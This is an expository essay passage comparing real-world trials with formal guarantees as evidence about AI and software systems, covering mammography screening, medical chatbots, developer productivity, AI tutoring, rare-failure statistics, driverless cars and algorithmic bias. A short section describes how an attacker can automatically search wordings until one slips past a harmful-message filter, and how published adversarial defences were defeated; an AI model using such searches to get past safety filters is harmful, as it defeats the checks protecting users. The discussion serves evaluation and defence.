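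Software that reads mammograms, the X-ray images used in breast cancer screening, has gone through most of these stages. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues ran such software on the earlier mammograms of 429 Swedish women whose cancer was found between two screening rounds (*Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, 2021). Larsen, Lee and colleagues ran a larger test on 117,709 past examinations from Norway (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, 2026). They used Transpara, a commercial program that scores each examination from 1 to 10. An older version gave the top score to 10 percent of examinations. These included 87 percent of the 737 cancers that radiologists had caught at screening and 45 percent of the 200 found within the next two years.

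Past screening records list only the cancers that somebody eventually found. If the software flags a tumour that two radiologists missed and that caused no symptoms for two years, a test on those records counts it as a false alarm. The records also cannot show whether a radiologist who saw a high score would have called the woman back for more tests.

In a silent run, the software assesses new cases before anyone knows their outcomes. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, which came close to this. The software read each mammogram alongside two radiologists who could not see its result. However, a high score from the software sent the examination to a joint conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Without that step, the researchers would have learned which extra women the software flagged but not how many of them had cancer.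 The three readers together did better than the conventional arrangement of two radiologists.

In a rollout, the software begins to affect patients. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes such a rollout in Germany. Two studies without random assignment found 17 and 18 percent more cancers with AI support, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel. The weakness of such comparisons is that radiologists or clinics that adopt a tool early may differ from the rest. If the starting order is random, the late starters can serve as a comparison group, and the rollout becomes a randomised trial at little extra cost.

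Monitoring matters because a product can come into wide use before anyone outside the company tests it, as Epic's first sepsis model did. The results are hard to interpret, because if an alert leads a doctor to treat an infection early and the patient never develops sepsis, the alert looks like a false alarm in the records.

### The MASAI mammography trial

In the Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), the software Transpara performed well in real use. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of screening. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, Transpara first scored the mammograms and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists then read the mammograms with a high score, and one radiologist read the rest.

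The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round is due. The number of cancers found at screening is a weaker measure, because it also rises if the software finds tumours that would never have caused harm. The trial was designed to show that the rate with AI was at most 20 percent higher than without it. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

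The upper end of the interval is just below 1.20, so the trial met its aim. But the interval also includes 1, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. The headline of Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* refers to "fewer missed cancer cases". The count was lower with AI (82 against 93), but the difference may be due to chance. The evidence for the other benefits is stronger. Screening with AI found 29 percent more cancers, and radiologists had 44 percent less reading. Specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups, so finding more cancers did not lead to more false alarms.

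Sensitivity was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without, which implies that screening caught about 338 of 420 known cancers with AI and 262 of 355 without. Because the groups were formed at random, they should have contained about the same number of cancers, yet doctors found 65 more in the AI group. Some of these would probably have surfaced at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. The European expert panel favours the first explanation, since most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. It also fits that sensitivity was higher for invasive cancers but not for the earliest, non-invasive kind. The next screening round should help to settle the question, because fewer cancers should remain if the software found them earlier.

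The trial had to be large because interval cancers are rare. The width of the confidence interval around the ratio depends mainly on the number of these cancers, 175 in all, and hardly on the number of healthy women. With a tenth of the women and the same rates, the confidence interval would have run from about one-third to more than two, too wide to base a decision on.

Even a large trial needs an interim check. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an interim analysis done to make sure that cancer detection had not fallen with AI. Among the first 80,033 women, the trial found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that just missed statistical significance.

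### Members of the public with a chatbot

The radiologists in MASAI were trained to judge the same images as the software. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested a far less structured use, in which people without medical training ask a language model for advice. They gave 1,298 adults in Britain up to two of ten written scenarios each, such as one about a sudden, severe headache. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

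Participants were randomly assigned to four groups, or *arms*. Three arms used a chatbot, each based on a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The fourth, the control group, used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each arm produced 600 responses. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Their answer on conditions counted as correct if at least one of those they named was on the doctors' list.

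When Bean and colleagues gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right action in 56.3 percent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2 percent. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, but named a relevant condition significantly more often. Its odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which implies a success rate of roughly 47 percent.

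| Arm | Relevant condition named by the model alone | Relevant condition mentioned in the conversation | Relevant conditions per final answer (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42–0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39–0.50 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34–0.43 |
| Control | – | – | 0.55–0.67 |

Part of the loss came from what people told the models. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the person's first message left out information the model needed. The rest of the loss came from the models' replies and how people used them. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which about a third were right, and people were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones. Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often, yet its users' final answers contained the fewest relevant conditions. In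 one case, two people described the symptoms of the same kind of brain haemorrhage in similar words. The model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

Two tests without human participants failed to predict these results. The models usually got passing scores on 236 related questions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing questions, but in several cases a model scored above 80 percent on a topic while people using it scored below 20 percent on the same topic. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 percent of cases, but the scenarios that were hard for them differed from those that were hard for people.

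This was still a test with written scenarios and healthy volunteers. A person with a real headache may describe it better than someone who has only read about one, or worse if they are frightened. The models date from 2024, and current ones are much stronger. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but think it is unclear whether their users would do better.

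### Where the 61 points went

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, used the data from that study to break down the fall from 95 to 34 percent. They changed one condition of the benchmark at a time. With questions that participants had written instead of the doctors' full descriptions, and only one message, the models' score fell to 83 percent. With the whole back-and-forth conversation, it fell to 64 percent. The last step, from the model's answer to the person's, brought it down to 34:

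95 − 34 = 12 (wording) + 19 (conversation) + 30 (the person's decision).

They call the first two conditions *task assumptions*. These are assumptions that the questions and conversations in a benchmark resemble those in real use, and researchers can test them by comparing sample conversations from both. *Outcome assumptions* are that the benchmark's score reflects what people then do or what happens to them, which no collection of conversations can show. Relying on the benchmark in this case meant assuming that people adopt the model's answer. Another outcome assumption is that a convenient substitute measure tracks the real goal. Raman and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which health workers thought more highly of patient notes written with a language model's help, but the help did not make them better at deciding which patients to test for diseases such as malaria.

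The figures of 12 and 19 depend on the order of the steps. If the researchers had first let the models converse with someone who gave the doctors' complete description, the score might have fallen only to 92 percent, because the models would already have had every symptom. The conversation would then account for 3 points and the participants' wording for 28. The sum would still be 31, because both orders end at 64 percent. But the sum stays the same only if the person's decision comes last, since people might follow good advice more often than bad. Raman and colleagues therefore treat the breakdown as a rough guide to which assumptions to test first.

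A benchmark that included ordinary people's questions and whole conversations would have predicted 64 percent instead of 95, which would have cut the gap to the observed result from 61 points to 30. The remaining gap depends on which suggestions people accept. Benchmark designers could try to simulate that choice, and *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes simulated users adapted to the setting. But the simulated patients in the original study performed far better than real people, so a simulator would first need to be checked against real people, which requires the experiment it is meant to replace.

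The breakdown comes from one study, and its percentages may not apply to others. Someone deciding whether to offer the chatbot needs to know whether people do better with it than without it, and the breakdown doesn't measure that. A model that scored 34 percent both on the benchmark and with users would still do worse than the control group's web searches.

### Programmers with and without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of AI tools in software development by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When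 they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Earlier studies had counted lines of code or the number of changes submitted, and AI can raise both without getting more work done, for instance by writing longer code. Becker and colleagues avoided this common error by listing the tasks beforehand, so that each task was the same with or without AI. They then measured how long the developers took.

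AI lengthened the developers' working time by 19 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 2 to 39. They had expected it to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a saving of 39 percent and machine-learning researchers 38 percent. Becker and colleagues did not conclude that AI slows down programmers in general. These developers knew their projects extremely well, and the projects had high standards for code, both of which leave less for a tool to contribute.

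In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that AI shortened the returning developers' tasks by 18 percent (interval from 38 percent shorter to 9 percent longer) and the new developers' tasks by 4 percent (15 percent shorter to 9 percent longer). The estimate for the returning group had moved by 37 percentage points in less than a year. However, both intervals include zero, and METR considers the new data only very weak evidence about the size of the change.

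METR had trouble measuring the time saved by AI because developers no longer wanted to work without it. Some declined to take part, and the drop in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Suppose a developer's tasks all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them but makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25 percent, but the experiment measures zero if the developer submits only the tasks that AI doesn't speed up. METR therefore thinks its estimates of the time saved are probably too low. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

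The more people rely on a tool, the harder it is to find a comparison group. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and randomly assigning developers instead of individual tasks. Assigning developers would stop them from holding back tasks but would deter even more of those who refuse to work without AI.

Surveying people is easier than running a trial. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Respondents also estimated that AI had raised the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025. That spring, the developers in the first trial were working more slowly with AI while believing they were faster. Both results may be right, since the people and the measures differed, but the trial is a good reason to discount the survey. METR's own staff, who knew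 about the earlier result, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

### AI tutors in three settings

Even a well-run trial measures a method's effect only in the place where it was run. A trial in Sierra Leone randomly assigned 48 mathematics classes in 12 schools either to their usual lessons or to lessons that included Google's Gemini. Teachers in the Gemini classes planned the activities and had pupils work in pairs on a shared device in about half of the lessons over eight weeks. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a gain of 0.26 standard deviations on a test written by an outside organisation, which would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. The interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, which is wide for a trial with 1,763 pupils because only 48 classes were randomised. Pupils who started out stronger gained more.

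*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Pupils who were behind in mathematics practised on the website Khan Academy during their regular remedial sessions, with an AI tutor, Khanmigo, one click away. The gain was 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, similar to earlier findings for Khan Academy without AI. The typical pupil messaged the tutor on only a third of practice days and in 17 percent of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on a suggested prompt.

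Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, studied 55 university classes with about 7,200 students. They let instructors design their own AI tools and randomly assigned classes to start using them immediately or a term later. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.26 standard deviations in the class-level analysis and by 0.32 in the student-level analysis.

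| Trial | How students used the AI | Comparison | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone (Google and Fab AI) | In pairs, in lessons their teachers planned | Usual lessons | +0.26 |
| Tennessee (Oreopoulos and Low) | When they chose to click, in remedial practice | Usual remedial sessions, some with other software | +0.06 to +0.08 |
| 19 universities (Li and colleagues) | Through tools their instructors designed | Classes that started a term later | +0.26 to +0.32 |

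The average of the three effects is about 0.2, roughly three times the gain in Tennessee. Li and colleagues point out that other major studies found that AI harmed learning. They attribute the difference to their instructors' knowledge of their own students. The Sierra Leone trial, in which teachers also shaped the lessons, is consistent with this. But no group in Li and colleagues' trial received a standard tool, so it can't show that the instructors' designs made the difference. The trials also differ in age group, subject, comparison and type of exam, any of which could affect the results.

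The choice of outcome can reverse a result even within one school. Oreopoulos and Low cite an experiment in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but then did worse on an exam without it. Students whose version gave hints instead of answers avoided this harm. Mondal and Bhardwaj use the term *temporal collapse* for the error of treating performance with AI as evidence of lasting ability. They describe 28 cases in which scores and usefulness diverged. Because they looked for such cases, their sample can't show how common these errors are.

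Readers can also take different numbers from the same trial. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, prefers 0.14 standard deviations as the result for Tennessee, which is the estimated effect of a full year of active participation. The smaller figures average over everyone randomly assigned to the program, including pupils who left the remedial sessions because they had improved. A school district deciding whether to pay about $15 per pupil should use the smaller figures, since it will pay for those pupils too.

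### Cost, delay and superseded versions

Field tests vary widely in size, length and cost. MASAI needed more than 100,000 women, and its final results appeared almost five years after the first enrolled. In METR's first trial, the developers' pay alone came to about $74,000 for some 490 hours of work. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 in total, not counting the doctors' time and the preparation. Almost any developer of a conversational product for the public could therefore afford to test it with a thousand ordinary people and written scenarios.

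Delay is harder to avoid, because the software changes while researchers work. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and published in February 2026. In mammography, the MASAI trial used version 1.7 of Transpara, but clinics could get version 2.1 from December 2024, more than a year before the trial's final results.

Larsen and colleagues used their replay to compare these two versions on the same mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that radiologists had caught, up from 87.1 percent. Of the 200 interval cancers, 23 moved up to the top score and 24 moved down from it, so the total barely changed. The newer version also gave the top score to 31 percent of the women whom radiologists had recalled unnecessarily, up from 25 percent. These results are reassuring about detection, but they don't extend MASAI's result to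 the newer version. Under MASAI's rules, the score decides which mammograms get a second reader, and the replay can't show whether radiologists would recall more healthy women with the newer version.

Google and Fab AI deliberately let the model change during their trial. Gemini 3.0 Pro replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro six weeks in, and the classes carried on with the new model, as they would have outside a trial. The result therefore applies to lessons with whichever Gemini model was current and can't be credited to either one. This makes it more useful to a school, whose model will also change, than to a developer who wants to know whether the new model teaches better. The trial covered nine weeks of lessons, and the report came out five months after they ended, so readers can't tell from it whether the gains last.

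A trial's findings about people may stay valid longer than its findings about the model. Patients will probably go on leaving out symptoms, and pupils ignoring a help button. Khan Academy has since changed Khanmigo to start by itself during practice, because pupils did not seek it out. Using Raman and colleagues' division, a team can recheck the task assumptions with a small sample of real conversations each time the model changes, and repeat the costly experiment with people only when it has reason to think they will use the new version differently.

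## Deciding when real-world data outweigh a guarantee

Rolnick and colleagues' reason for ranking real-world tests above most guarantees, that guarantees often require unrealistic assumptions, is the core of an argument with four steps:

1. A guarantee applies to a system in use only if its assumptions hold there.
2. Whether they hold is a question of fact, which no proof can answer.
3. The data that would answer it usually also show directly how well the method performs.
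4. Where such data exist, they should therefore decide.

Suppose a hospital buys diagnostic software that uses conformal prediction, with a guarantee that its prediction sets contain the right diagnosis 90 percent of the time. The guarantee assumes that the hospital's patients resemble the calibration cases, and checking this requires cases with known diagnoses. With 1,000 such cases, the hospital can measure how often the sets contain the right diagnosis to within about two percentage points, so the guarantee adds very little.

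The argument works well for uses like this one, where failures are common and somebody soon learns the right answer. But each step has exceptions, including some of the uses where mistakes do the most harm.

### Guarantees about the program alone

Some guarantees assume nothing about the data. Differential privacy, for example, limits leakage for every dataset and every adversary, so no fact about patients or attackers can invalidate it. The guarantee holds as long as the program matches the proof, but many DP-SGD programs don't match theirs.

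Researchers can also prove that a small neural network never gives certain outputs. Take a network with two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and two hidden units that output zero whenever their sum is negative:

h₁ = max(0, a − b), h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1).

The network's output is y = h₁ + h₂. Testing can't establish that y never exceeds 1, because there are infinitely many inputs. But each unit is either on or off, so there are only four cases to check. The output is 2a − 1 with both units on, a − b with only h₁ on, a + b − 1 with only h₂ on, and 0 with both off. None of these can exceed 1 while a and b stay in their range.

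In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) automated such proofs for 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 hidden units, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰ cases to check, but their program can rule out most of these in bulk. They proved that 42 of the networks never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within a stated range of distances and speeds. They also found an input on which one network broke a different rule.

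These proofs also usually assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used the rounding to construct images that networks misclassified although a verifier had certified that they would not. A proof also covers only the property specified. It can't establish that the sensors report the other aircraft's position correctly, or that turning left is good advice. A network of 300 units is also tiny by current standards.

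The argument's premise is a little too strong, because some guarantees assume only that the program does what the proof describes, and a developer can check that without real-world data.

### Assumptions that researchers can make true

Researchers can also arrange for some assumptions to hold. Suppose they test an AI tutor in 20 classes and draw lots to decide which ten get it. If the tutor made no difference to any class, the scores would have been the same whichever ten were drawn. The researchers can therefore use the actual scores to calculate the difference between the two groups under each of the 184,756 possible draws. If only 1 percent of draws give a difference at least as large as the actual one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

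This calculation assumes only that the draw was random, and the researchers carried out the draw themselves. It assumes nothing about how scores are distributed or how the classes came to be in the trial. A mapmaker who picks test squares at random from the whole map also carries out the random selection, as does a programmer who writes the code for Poisson subsampling. The assumption of randomness could still be false, but it can be checked against the records of the procedure.

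Randomized trials can fail in practice, as when developers in METR's trial held back some of their tasks. Random assignment also doesn't show that a result holds outside the trial's setting.

### Failures too rare to count

Checking performance directly requires enough failures to count, or enough trials for their absence to mean something. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the other trials, it gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives an upper limit on p with 95 percent confidence:

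(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 0.3 percent. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes three million trials without a failure.

Under aviation rules, a failure that could destroy an airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this through testing takes three billion hours without a failure. Running day and night, one unit would need about 340,000 years, and 10,000 units would need about 34 years.

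In 1993, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considered an even stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. That is an average of ten billion hours between failures. Observing one failure would take, on average, 1.14 million years with one unit or 114 years with 10,000.

One way to estimate a program's reliability is to extrapolate from the repair of earlier bugs. In one experiment, a program failed on 98 percent of inputs after programmers removed one bug and on 0.08 percent after they removed six. If that trend continued, they would reach the reliability target after removing 23 bugs, but the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs, the figure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

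Testing faster than real use helps when the system receives inputs infrequently. If it receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the target requires about 1.3 years of testing. By contrast, flight-control software handles ten or more inputs a second, and a test run takes about as long as the flight it imitates. Many machine-learning systems receive inputs infrequently, such as one that reads a few scans a day. But even at one input a day, the tester would need some 400 million realistic cases with known answers.

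Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and take a majority vote of their outputs. If each version fails once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in 100 million hours. But if 1 percent of failures affect all the versions at once, perhaps because every team misread the same requirement, the vote fails about once in a million hours, more than 30 times as often. Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment can establish independence at such low failure rates and that intuition is too weak a reason to assume it.

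Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that only relatively modest claims of reliability can be scientifically justified. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler of NASA concluded that life-critical uses require formal mathematical validation, which is feasible only if engineers design the system for it from the start, for example by keeping the number of interacting parts low. Few machine-learning systems are designed this way.

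### Road deaths and Waymo's 271 million miles

Driving is a harder case than flight control because nobody has a formal definition of good driving to prove a system against. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety through test driving alone. Their benchmark for human drivers was the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

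| What the driving should show, with 95 percent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate lower than the human one, if it really is 20 percent lower (80 percent chance of detecting this) | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

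The 275 million miles come from applying the 3/n rule to deaths. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance and about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015.

Waymo, the company that grew out of that project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers on the same kinds of road in the same counties, weighted by where its cars drive most. Its figures imply about 183 crashes with injuries, 82 percent fewer than the 1,024 expected of average human drivers over the same distance. The human figure includes a correction for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without the correction, the reduction would still be about 74 percent.

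*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, gives an outside estimate, based on about 50 million miles, that injury crashes were 81 percent below the human rate and all police-reportable crashes 68 percent below. The reduction in all crashes was 35 percent in San Francisco and 71 percent in Los Angeles. Real-world data on injuries are therefore plentiful, and no theorem could add much to them.

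Waymo does not report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant comparison. Its data show about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, compared with 58 expected from human drivers. With only three crashes observed, the true average could plausibly be as high as nine, which would still be about 85 percent below 58. But we can't estimate from these crashes how many fatal ones to expect over billions of miles.

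If Waymo's cars had been in no fatal crashes, the 3/n rule would put their rate below 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. But the human rate covers the whole country, including freeways and rural roads, whereas Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's vehicles travel only on urban roads mapped in advance. The comparison also depends on what counts as a failure. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports a death in Dallas that August, after the period that the data cover. Waymo counts any crash in which its vehicle was hit, regardless of fault, so this death would count even though another car hit the man first.

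Each death raises the mileage needed. For each total number of deaths, the table gives the mileage at which the upper 95 percent limit on the death rate falls to the human rate of 1.09.

| Deaths observed | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

If Waymo's true death rate were 80 percent below the human rate, 578 million miles would produce 1.3 deaths on average, with an 87 percent chance of no more than two. A large improvement can therefore be detected in far fewer than the 11 billion miles needed to detect a 20 percent improvement. Quartz reported that Waymo had driven over 220 million miles through March 2026, so the company was adding about 50 million miles a quarter. At that pace it would reach 578 million around the end of 2027.

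The total would also combine many versions of the software, and the 3/n rule assumes that the system stays the same. Waymo acknowledges that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for a reliable comparison. To get evidence about deaths sooner, it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on how accurate the simulator is.

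Most of these miles come from a taxi service that was already open to the public. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that it might be impossible to measure safety accurately until very many driverless cars were on the road. Regulators therefore have to decide whether to allow the cars before they have the data that would justify the decision. Kalra and Paddock suggest pilot studies, simulations, and rules that regulators plan from the start to revise as results come in.

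### Inputs that somebody chooses

Random samples are also a poor guide when an attacker is searching for failures. Suppose a filter for harmful messages misses one wording in a million. A test on 10,000 messages will almost certainly find no failures, and ordinary users will rarely meet one. But an attacker whose program tries 10,000 wordings an hour will find one that gets through in about 100 hours and can then reuse it.

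Testing with known attacks is better than testing with random inputs, but it gives little evidence about attacks that nobody has tried yet. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences against images that attackers alter slightly to fool a classifier. All nine came from papers accepted at one leading conference that year. Seven relied on the same weakness, which made standard attacks fail without making the classifier robust. With new attacks, they defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

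A proof can cover every attack of a given kind, such as every change to an image below a certain size. That is a strong reason to prefer a guarantee when defending against attackers. But an attacker who can rotate the picture or put a sticker on the object may not need to keep the change small, so anyone relying on the proof has to ask whether its assumptions about the attacker are realistic.

### Real data that measure the wrong thing

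Data from the right setting can still mislead if the recorded outcome is not the one that matters. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care, using records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients with scores in the top 3 percent entered the care programme automatically.

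At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. The gap arose because the program predicted the cost of a patient's care, and Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. The program predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a test of those predictions would not have revealed the problem. If the program had treated equally sick patients equally, Black patients would have made up 46.5 percent of those selected automatically instead of 17.7 percent.

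Another measurement from the same hospital's records, the number of illnesses, exposed the problem. More data of the same kind would only have given a more precise measurement of the wrong quantity. A guarantee would not have helped either, since a model's prediction sets for costs can contain the true cost 90 percent of the time even if the model ranks patients unfairly. Obermeyer and colleagues also trained their own models to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14 percent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted costs and 27 percent when it predicted active chronic conditions.

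Wrong labels are a reason to choose carefully which data to judge a method by, but they are not a reason to trust a proof. Someone who knows the field has to ask what the recorded outcome leaves out.

### Choosing a method before the data arrive

Even when data will eventually decide, a team has to choose a method before it has any from the intended use. Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, defends guarantees as a guide for this situation. The method in question starts from a set of candidate rules that somebody fixes in advance and picks the rule with the fewest errors on the training data. If the cases are independent draws from one population, then with probability at least 1 − δ the chosen rule's true error is within ε of that of the best rule in the set, provided that the number of training cases is at least

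C · (d + ln(1/δ)) / ε².

C is a constant. The *VC dimension* d measures how flexible the set is. It is the largest number of cases that the set's rules can label in every possible way. For straight lines that divide points on a plane into two classes, d is 3. The formula holds for every population. Halving ε takes four times as many cases.

The guarantee limits only how much worse the learned rule can be than the best rule in the chosen set. If the best straight line gets 20 percent of cases wrong and ε is two points, the learned line gets at most 22 percent wrong. If the best line gets 45 percent wrong, the learned line could get up to 47 percent wrong. Choosing a good set in advance requires knowledge of the problem, because the *no-free-lunch theorems* show that every learning method fails on some problems that another method could solve.

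Critics dismiss guarantees that hold only under certain assumptions. Sterkenburg replies that no method of learning from experience has an absolute justification, and that people always start from beliefs they have no current reason to doubt. A guarantee relative to those beliefs is useful because it identifies a good way to proceed from them. The same reply applies to real-world tests, which also depend on assumptions. These tests usually deserve more weight than theorems because they need fewer assumptions.

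Sterkenburg concedes that the guarantee has several limits. It describes how the procedure behaves before anyone draws the data, and strictly speaking does not apply to the particular rule the procedure produces. Developers of neural networks also tend to find their designs by trial and error, without a clear idea of the assumptions they are building in, and then judge the result on separate test data. A guarantee that depends on assumptions nobody can state is little help in choosing a design.

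### What Europe's aviation regulator asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for both proof and tests. For conventional software, it accepts a standard called DO-178C in the United States and ED-12C in Europe. Developers must trace every requirement to the code and to tests. For the most critical software, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. A supplement allows formal proofs to replace some tests. Developers don't have to measure a failure rate, because the standard's drafters had no confidence in the available methods for predicting one.

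EASA's 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, not fully autonomous ones. Applicants have to define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that their data cover them. They also have to keep a separate test set, state a quantified limit on how much worse the model may do on new cases, and check that limit against the test set. They have to show that the model is stable under small changes to its inputs, and formal methods are one accepted way to do this. Once the system is in service, the operator has to keep collecting data about its safety.

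For a function whose failure could destroy the aircraft, neither the guarantee's limit nor the test set will show a failure rate anywhere near as low as one in a billion hours. Either the rest of the aircraft has to be able to contain the failure, or the function has to stay in conventional software.

### Which evidence should lead

When a fair test gives a result that would be very unlikely under a guarantee, the sensible conclusion is that the system violates one of the theorem's assumptions. For example, if a theorem limits a model's error rate to 5 percent, the probability of 12 or more errors in 100 test cases is at most about 0.4 percent, so 12 errors would be strong evidence of a violation. Seven errors would not be, because a model with an error rate of exactly 5 percent would make at least that many in 23 percent of such tests. A good test result doesn't establish that the assumptions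 hold, so it gives no reason to rely on the guarantee in another setting.

| Situation | Evidence that should lead | What other evidence adds |
|---|---|---|
| Failures are common and the right answers become known, as with crop maps | Test data from the setting of use | A theorem gives the margin of error |
| The result depends on how people respond, as with AI tutors | A randomised trial | Earlier tests show whether a trial is worth its cost |
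| Somebody is trying to make the system fail or leak | A guarantee against every attack of a realistic kind, with code that matches the proof | Audits and new attacks can refute the claim |
| Failures are rare and disastrous, and engineers can define them formally, as in the aircraft networks | Proof, for the parts small enough to verify | Tests cover the sensors, the hardware and the other parts |
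| Failures are rare and disastrous, and nobody can define them formally, as in driving | Data on related but more frequent failures, from a rollout that expands in stages | Simulations and design arguments support the first stages |
| The recorded outcome is a stand-in, such as cost for illness | A direct measure of the real outcome, even from a small sample | Neither a proof nor more data about the stand-in can settle the matter |
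| No data from the intended use exist yet | Tests in the most similar setting, and guarantees whose assumptions experts find plausible | A pilot should replace both as soon as possible |
| A fair test exceeds a guaranteed limit by more than chance explains | The test data | The proof's list of assumptions shows where to look for the cause |
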